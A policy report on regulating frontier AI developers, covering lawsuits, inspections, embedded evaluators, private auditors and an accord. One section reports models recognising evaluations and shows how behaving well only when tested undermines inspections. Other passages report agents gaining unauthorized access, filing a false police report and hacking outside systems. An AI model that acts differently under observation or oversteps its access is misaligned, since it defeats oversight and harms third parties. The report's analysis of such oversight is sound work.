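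OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). A court may have to decide who is right about the documents. A judge can order a company to answer a subpoena, but suing gives the state broader access to records and witnesses.

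California sued less than seven weeks after its September subpoena, which is fast by European standards. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

### Other states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June. According to Barmann, the state claims that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

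To prove deception, the states generally have to identify what OpenAI said about safety and show that it was likely to mislead an ordinary user. State consumer laws typically allow courts to impose civil penalties and to order a company to change its practices and return money to customers.

These suits concern harm to individual users rather than the mass-casualty events that SB 53 addresses, but they could still influence how developers handle severe risks. If the states win, companies that advertise a model as safe will have a reason to keep evidence for the claim, but also to say less about safety, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to promise less.

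### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, works more like the European Commission. It can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice after a hearing before one of its own judges, and the company can then appeal to a court.

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), which also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

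The FTC has not yet said what remedy it wants. To prove deception, it would have to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it could affect the consumer's choices. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

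An FTC deception claim fits a broken safety promise quite well when consumers rely on the promise. A parent might choose a chatbot because the company says it is safe for children, but few people choose one because the company promised to isolate its test computers. The FTC may therefore find it harder to show that a false statement about testing mattered to customers. An unfairness claim might suit a case about an escaped agent better, but the FTC would have to count the owner of a hacked website as a consumer the law protects.

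The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under its general powers, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks an FTC order. Its orders in privacy cases have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. A similar order could put an AI developer under long-term supervision without any new safety law. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios.

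### The nonprofits' attempt to stop development

Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and four did so in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as fellow plaintiffs. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

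Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, which may help groups that campaign on AI safety. The plaintiffs then have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. They cannot collect civil penalties, and their complaint asks only for court orders.

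Much of the complaint's opening argument relies on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go very badly with AI, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These warnings help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but they may undermine a claim of fraud, because a company that announces a risk is not hiding it. If a court treated public warnings as grounds for shutting a company down, lawyers at rival companies would advise their executives to stop giving them.

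The complaint's list of actual incidents seems more useful in court. In one, an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in another, an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. A judge could respond to such incidents by ordering testing and monitoring. The plaintiffs are asking for much more, and a court may be reluctant to halt an industry's research when legislators have chosen to regulate it.

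### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all the state AI safety laws. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that called for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim about the president is well founded. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law, but only with authority from Congress, which has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI.

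Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes an early court fight over Colorado's AI law. The case may not settle the legal position of California's SB 53, because the two laws differ in scope. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes Colorado's law as covering the development and use of "high-risk" AI systems, whereas SB 53 focuses on the development of frontier models.

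Congress poses the more serious threat to state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover laws on AI development, and the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

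Barmann reported in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' midterm gains will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Supporters of a federal standard can fairly argue that developers should not have to answer to several states for the same model. The June draft would have required more frequent audits than any state does. But a freeze on state laws would suspend state enforcement at once, while a federal auditing system would take time to build. General consumer protection laws might survive a freeze that applied only to laws on AI development. California could then lose its power to enforce SB 53 but still continue its suit against OpenAI.

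## How inspections of AI developers work

During an inspection, officials choose what to look at instead of relying on what a company chooses to send in response to a written demand. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied on documents, and no authority appears to have announced an inspection of a frontier developer's offices. The best guides to how such an inspection would work are older regulated industries and the private evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have recently let into their buildings.

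### From choosing a target to checking the repair

An authority may choose a company for inspection because of a complaint or an accident, by rotation, or at random. There are so few frontier developers that an AI agency could inspect them all. Deciding what to examine at each one is harder, since a developer may have dozens of model versions and a long list of written promises. If an employee reported that Larkfield, the invented developer, had skipped its network break-in test, inspectors would know which promise to check first.

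Inspectors need a legal right to enter a developer's premises. In the United States, a business owner can generally turn a safety inspector away until the inspector obtains a warrant, under the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in Marshall v. Barlow's. Courts make exceptions for closely regulated trades such as mining and firearms dealing. SB 53 gives nobody a right of entry. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) presents the European Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 as a power to inspect models. Those powers cover documents and the model itself but apparently not offices.

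Once inside, inspectors compare staff accounts with the company's records. At Larkfield they would ask for the log of the break-in test, find none, and ask the specialists what they were doing that week. The inspectors' written finding should identify the duty Larkfield broke and the evidence of the breach. Larkfield would normally get a chance to reply before the authority ordered a correction.

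At the follow-up visit, inspectors check that Larkfield tested the same model it is selling. They can do this by comparing the fingerprint in the test record with the fingerprint of the model on sale. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors also need the full test transcripts, because the record could be correctly dated even if specialists spent only an afternoon on a two-week test.

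### What inspectors can examine

Test records show whether a test took place, on which version, and how hard the testers tried. A company's summary of these records can mislead, even unintentionally. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and criticized the survey's sample size and wording. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

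Internal versions of a document can reveal more than published ones. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

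Logs record what models and people did, including things that nobody noticed at the time. METR read thousands of them when it helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But logs contain only what the developer set its systems to record, so an empty search result may mean that nothing happened or that the event was not recorded. Inspectors also cannot read millions of lines themselves, so they have to rely on search tools, possibly the company's own, or on another AI model.

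To examine security, inspectors can list who can copy the model weights and hire specialists to try to steal them. The result holds only for the day of the attempt, since the company may change its access rules the following week. Inspectors learn even less from a written security policy, because staff may have ignored it for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the wider point that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A company might have an excellent monitoring system that covers only some of the places where staff use the model.

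Employees can explain decisions that look strange in the files and mention files that inspectors didn't know to request. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But employees also have jobs and colleagues to protect, and the company may decide who talks to inspectors. Even candid employees can be wrong, and METR found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's.

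Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of what it can do, but an inspector who tests it without its surrounding software may underestimate the agent that customers use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

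### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models can now spot tests. If a model behaves differently when it spots one, the test reveals little about how it usually behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

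An example with invented numbers shows how much a test could be weakened if models can recognise it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a model would misuse access to a network. A well-behaved model always passes their test, and a badly behaved one that doesn't recognise the test passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the inspectors can lower their estimate from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose that a badly behaved model recognises 96% of tests and always passes those. It will pass about 96% of the time overall, and a pass lowers their estimate only to about 19%.

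That is close to the worst case, and the institute's figure does not establish that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model might have the same suspicion during ordinary work. A failed test is still strong evidence, because the model misbehaved when it had reason to be careful. Inspectors can partly avoid the problem by reading logs of real work, where the model had less reason to expect a test.

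### Scheduled, unannounced and continuous inspection

A scheduled visit is the cheapest kind of inspection, and it lets the company have the right people and files ready. It also gives the company time to correct lapses before inspectors arrive. Given two weeks' notice, Larkfield could run its missing test and truthfully tell inspectors that it had done so. Only the dates in the records would show that the test came after the release.

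An unannounced visit gives a developer no time to prepare. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to make such visits. Officials can buy samples under a false identity and enter business premises. The AI Act extends these rules to finished AI systems, while the Commission supervises the underlying general-purpose models under separate articles of the Act.

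Surprise inspections are probably less useful at an AI developer than in a restaurant kitchen. The evidence is on servers, perhaps in another country, and inspectors may need weeks of help from employees to find it. An order forbidding the company to delete anything would protect much of it just as well. A surprise visit could still expose safeguards that exist mainly for visitors, such as a monitoring system whose alerts nobody normally reads.

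Under continuous supervision, the same officials watch one company all year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank companies in 2014, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2015). These teams spend most of their time on reports from the bank, some of which arrive daily. They also meet its managers regularly and examine particular subjects in depth.

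Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for similar supervision of AI companies, with wide access to information and the power to block, delay or reverse a model's release. A company can learn to satisfy a fixed annual checklist more easily than it can prepare for officials who may ask for anything. AI development also moves too fast for annual visits. The worst dangers may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, when there is no product launch to prompt an inspection. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument because experimental models were behind it.

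The most obvious objection is cost. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, more than the 72 people in the AI Office's safety and compliance teams. That is a small number for such a rich industry, and banks already pay fees towards their own supervision. Recruiting enough qualified people would probably be harder than paying them.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Banks answer supervisors candidly partly because supervisors keep the answers confidential, but this confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisors' work. At AI developers, each additional person with access to model weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them, though supervisors could reduce this risk by working only on the developer's machines.

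Supervisors who spend years working alongside one company's staff may also start to share its outlook, or hope for a job there. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wills borrows remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

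Even supervisors who spot problems may fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve (2023). The supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but did not force the bank to correct them in time.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

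Private evaluators are the closest thing AI developers have to resident inspectors. METR compared several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic went further in October, announcing that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants public accountability for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them.

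Six METR staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and tools similar to those the company's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories Anthropic set in advance. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic decides what falls within these categories, which include customer data and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may tell the public whether it considers a removal justified.

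METR's first large assessment shows how much this power can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

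Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's UK head refused in a letter on 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, which White (2026) called a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December.

OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but thought the evaluators' access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce, one of the four, agrees about the access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes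 "scoped rules of access".

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |
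| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | The first phase covers that run only | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults; six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |

Transluce and Apollo must let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators can tell readers if removals affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

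Critics told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not pre-approved that employee, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage an employee who knew about a skipped test from telling the evaluators. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that the field has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

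Neither arrangement is a state inspection, although Anthropic compares its own to resident bank examiners. A bank must admit its examiners, whereas OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who enter and decides on each request for more access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that any authority METR has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes. If METR discovered that a developer had skipped a promised test, it could publish the finding, subject to redactions, but it could not fine the company or order it to run the test.

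Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work and, according to IT之家, no donations from AI companies or their employees. It has also publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties have not stopped it from speaking openly.

These evaluators could still make a state inspection much easier. METR published a list of the important evidence that Anthropic did and did not let it discuss. An authority with the power to demand documents could use that list to decide what to request. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has set 15 December as the date for its proposal on how governments could support such evaluators.

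### Whether inspections change what companies do

Researchers have studied the effects of random inspections in other industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but did not. Over the following four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

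A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat was less encouraging. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for about half of them, assigning the extra visits at random. Those plants became only slightly more likely to comply.

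The Gujarat researchers blamed poor targeting of the extra visits, which were assigned at random. The regulator normally sent its inspectors to the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. On the random visits, inspectors found fewer of the extreme polluters for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

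Targeting cannot be the whole explanation, because California's inspections were random too. The trials also measured different things. California's measured the effect of receiving an inspection, while Gujarat's measured the effect of adding more inspections to an existing programme, which may already have caught the worst offenders. The cost of compliance may also matter. A workplace can often fix a hazard once, for example by putting a guard on a machine, but pollution equipment costs money every day it runs, and a plant can switch it off when the inspector leaves.

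Like the California workplaces, AI developers would be new to inspection, and a first visit might uncover problems that are easy to fix, such as a former contractor's access to model weights. But their more burdensome duties are closer to those in Gujarat. Thorough testing delays every release, and a company can cut it back as soon as inspectors stop looking. Extra visits will probably do little to enforce such duties unless inspectors know where to look and the company expects a real penalty for an ordinary breach.

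Nobody could repeat either trial with only five or six AI developers, and neither trial measured anything as rare as a catastrophe. An agency could still randomise within companies. It could pick some promises from each developer's safety framework at random, pick others because of tips or incidents, and compare how many breaches each method found. A developer would then have to assume that any of its promises might be inspected.

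## Private auditors paid by the companies they check

Few public officials can read a frontier developer's test records and notice what is missing. Lawmakers can work around this shortage by making each developer hire a private auditor. The developer pays, so the state spends little, and an audit firm can offer salaries that a government can't. Governments have long relied on private auditors to check company accounts and factory emissions, and in the EU, private "notified bodies" certify some products before sale.

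Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they check are also their clients. An auditor who reports a serious breach may lose next year's contract to a more lenient rival. The pressure could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with two of them as clients would lose half its frontier business by upsetting one.

Auditors have a reason to be honest, since a company gains little from buying a report that nobody believes. But an auditor may lose its reputation only after the harm is done. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. The scandal destroyed the audit firm in 2002, after Enron's investors had lost their money.

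### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

Large developers, meaning those above the law's computing and revenue thresholds, must hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began work that month would find a framework only days old, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

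Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, report on each new model, send summaries to the state about the risks from models used internally, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor could give a developer a clean report without checking whether the developer had reported every incident, unless the developer had committed to reporting them in its framework.

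The Act has several rules on independence:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

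These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These limits help protect secrets, but they may leave the auditor with little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding, and the state with little to examine if it doubts the auditor.

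Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but apparently only in redacted form. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

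A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. An unfavourable report carries no penalty itself, but if an auditor wrote that Larkfield, the invented developer, had skipped its promised network break-in test, the attorney general would have the evidence for a case. Larkfield therefore has a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if Illinois has judged them at least substantially equivalent. Those rules would also have to require independent audits. There is no such federal requirement yet, only a voluntary promise.

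### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

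- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
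- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company deals with the problems they find.

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, is a vice chair. The task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss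 new laws or rules.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, task force officials and the companies agreed on some, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

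A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators and may try to count them as their auditors.

The accord between the White House and major AI developers can't be enforced. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the promises "morally binding". A company that hasn't hired an auditor by December 31 will owe no fine, but if it falsely claimed to have hired one, the FTC or a state could try to treat the claim as deception.

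The best argument for the accord is that its signatories should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, while Congress remains at an impasse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the accord was a start, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Legislators could then write better audit rules by learning from early audits that went wrong, and the auditors would already have some practice.

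Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves without legal consequences. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

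A voluntary start may also become a substitute for a law. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who treated the accord as if it had already achieved its goal. If enough politicians agree with Sacks, the companies will have little reason to expect anything stricter.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This matters for the accord because an internal team can do little if executives ignore it. The board committee might help if its members are willing to overrule the executives. But none of the four layers requires a company to show an auditor's findings to the government or the public.

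### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the same pollution regulator as in their inspection trial. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

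The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the old system, and for two years the other 233 had a new one:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant by lottery, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund. It was high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements properly.
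- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants, soon after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants again.

In the second year, the researchers also tied part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal.

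Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that ordinary firms in Gujarat had been giving plants the readings they were paying for, so the problem went beyond the few dishonest firms that a licensing scheme might have removed.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest audits might have achieved much less if nobody had been ready to act on them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

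The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. It is also easier to catch an auditor lying about soot than about a safety framework, because a second engineer can measure the soot again and compare the result with a legal limit.

### Which of Gujarat's safeguards the AI schemes have

Neither Illinois nor the White House has adopted any of the three in full:

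| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A lottery | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The developer, but not according to the result | Not specified, presumably the company |
| Who rechecks the auditor's work | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody | Nobody, though a board committee receives the auditor's reports |
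| Who receives the findings | The regulator | State officials and the public, with redactions | The board committee |

Central payment would be the easiest reform to add. Illinois already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could let the agency collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Developers would spend about as much as before, but an auditor would no longer depend on them for its next contract.

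Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified auditors. An auditor might have a conflict of interest with a particular developer, and a developer could reasonably object to an auditor it didn't choose seeing its most valuable secrets. A state could handle both problems by approving a small pool of auditors, letting developers object to some for specific reasons, and choosing at random from the rest. Even a lottery among three firms would stop a developer from replacing an auditor for being too strict.

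Back-checks could work better for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model that the auditor examined, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. A second team could rerun some of the tests on that copy, although results vary a little between runs. The team could also check simple facts, such as whether Larkfield's specialists spent two weeks on the break-in test. Differences of judgement would be harder to settle, because the state could not assume that the auditor had lied if two competent teams disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough.

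American accounting reform offers a weaker option, in which the company still pays the auditor. After Enron, Congress took the choice of auditor away from a listed company's executives and gave it to independent directors. It also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. The accord's board committee is similar to those independent directors, but it only has to receive the auditor's reports, not choose the auditor.

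### How delegation failed at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies select employees to act on its behalf and confirm that parts of a new aircraft meet the safety rules, because it could never employ enough specialists to check everything itself. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX complied with those rules, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

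The MAX had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Key FAA staff did not understand the change until after a MAX crashed in October 2018. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

A committee of the House of Representatives found in the 2020 final report on its investigation that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety problems without passing them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure in this role, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people to supervise some 1,500 of these employees.

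The FAA had kept the legal power to examine MCAS itself but did not know enough to see that it should. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a developer changed a model after the audit, for example by giving it new tools, and nobody told officials that the auditor had examined an earlier version.

Illinois's auditors will at least work for a different company from the one they check, so a developer's managers will not control their promotions. In other ways, Illinois will have less protection than the FAA had, because the FAA employed its own engineers and could refuse to approve an aircraft, while SB 315 gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a model.

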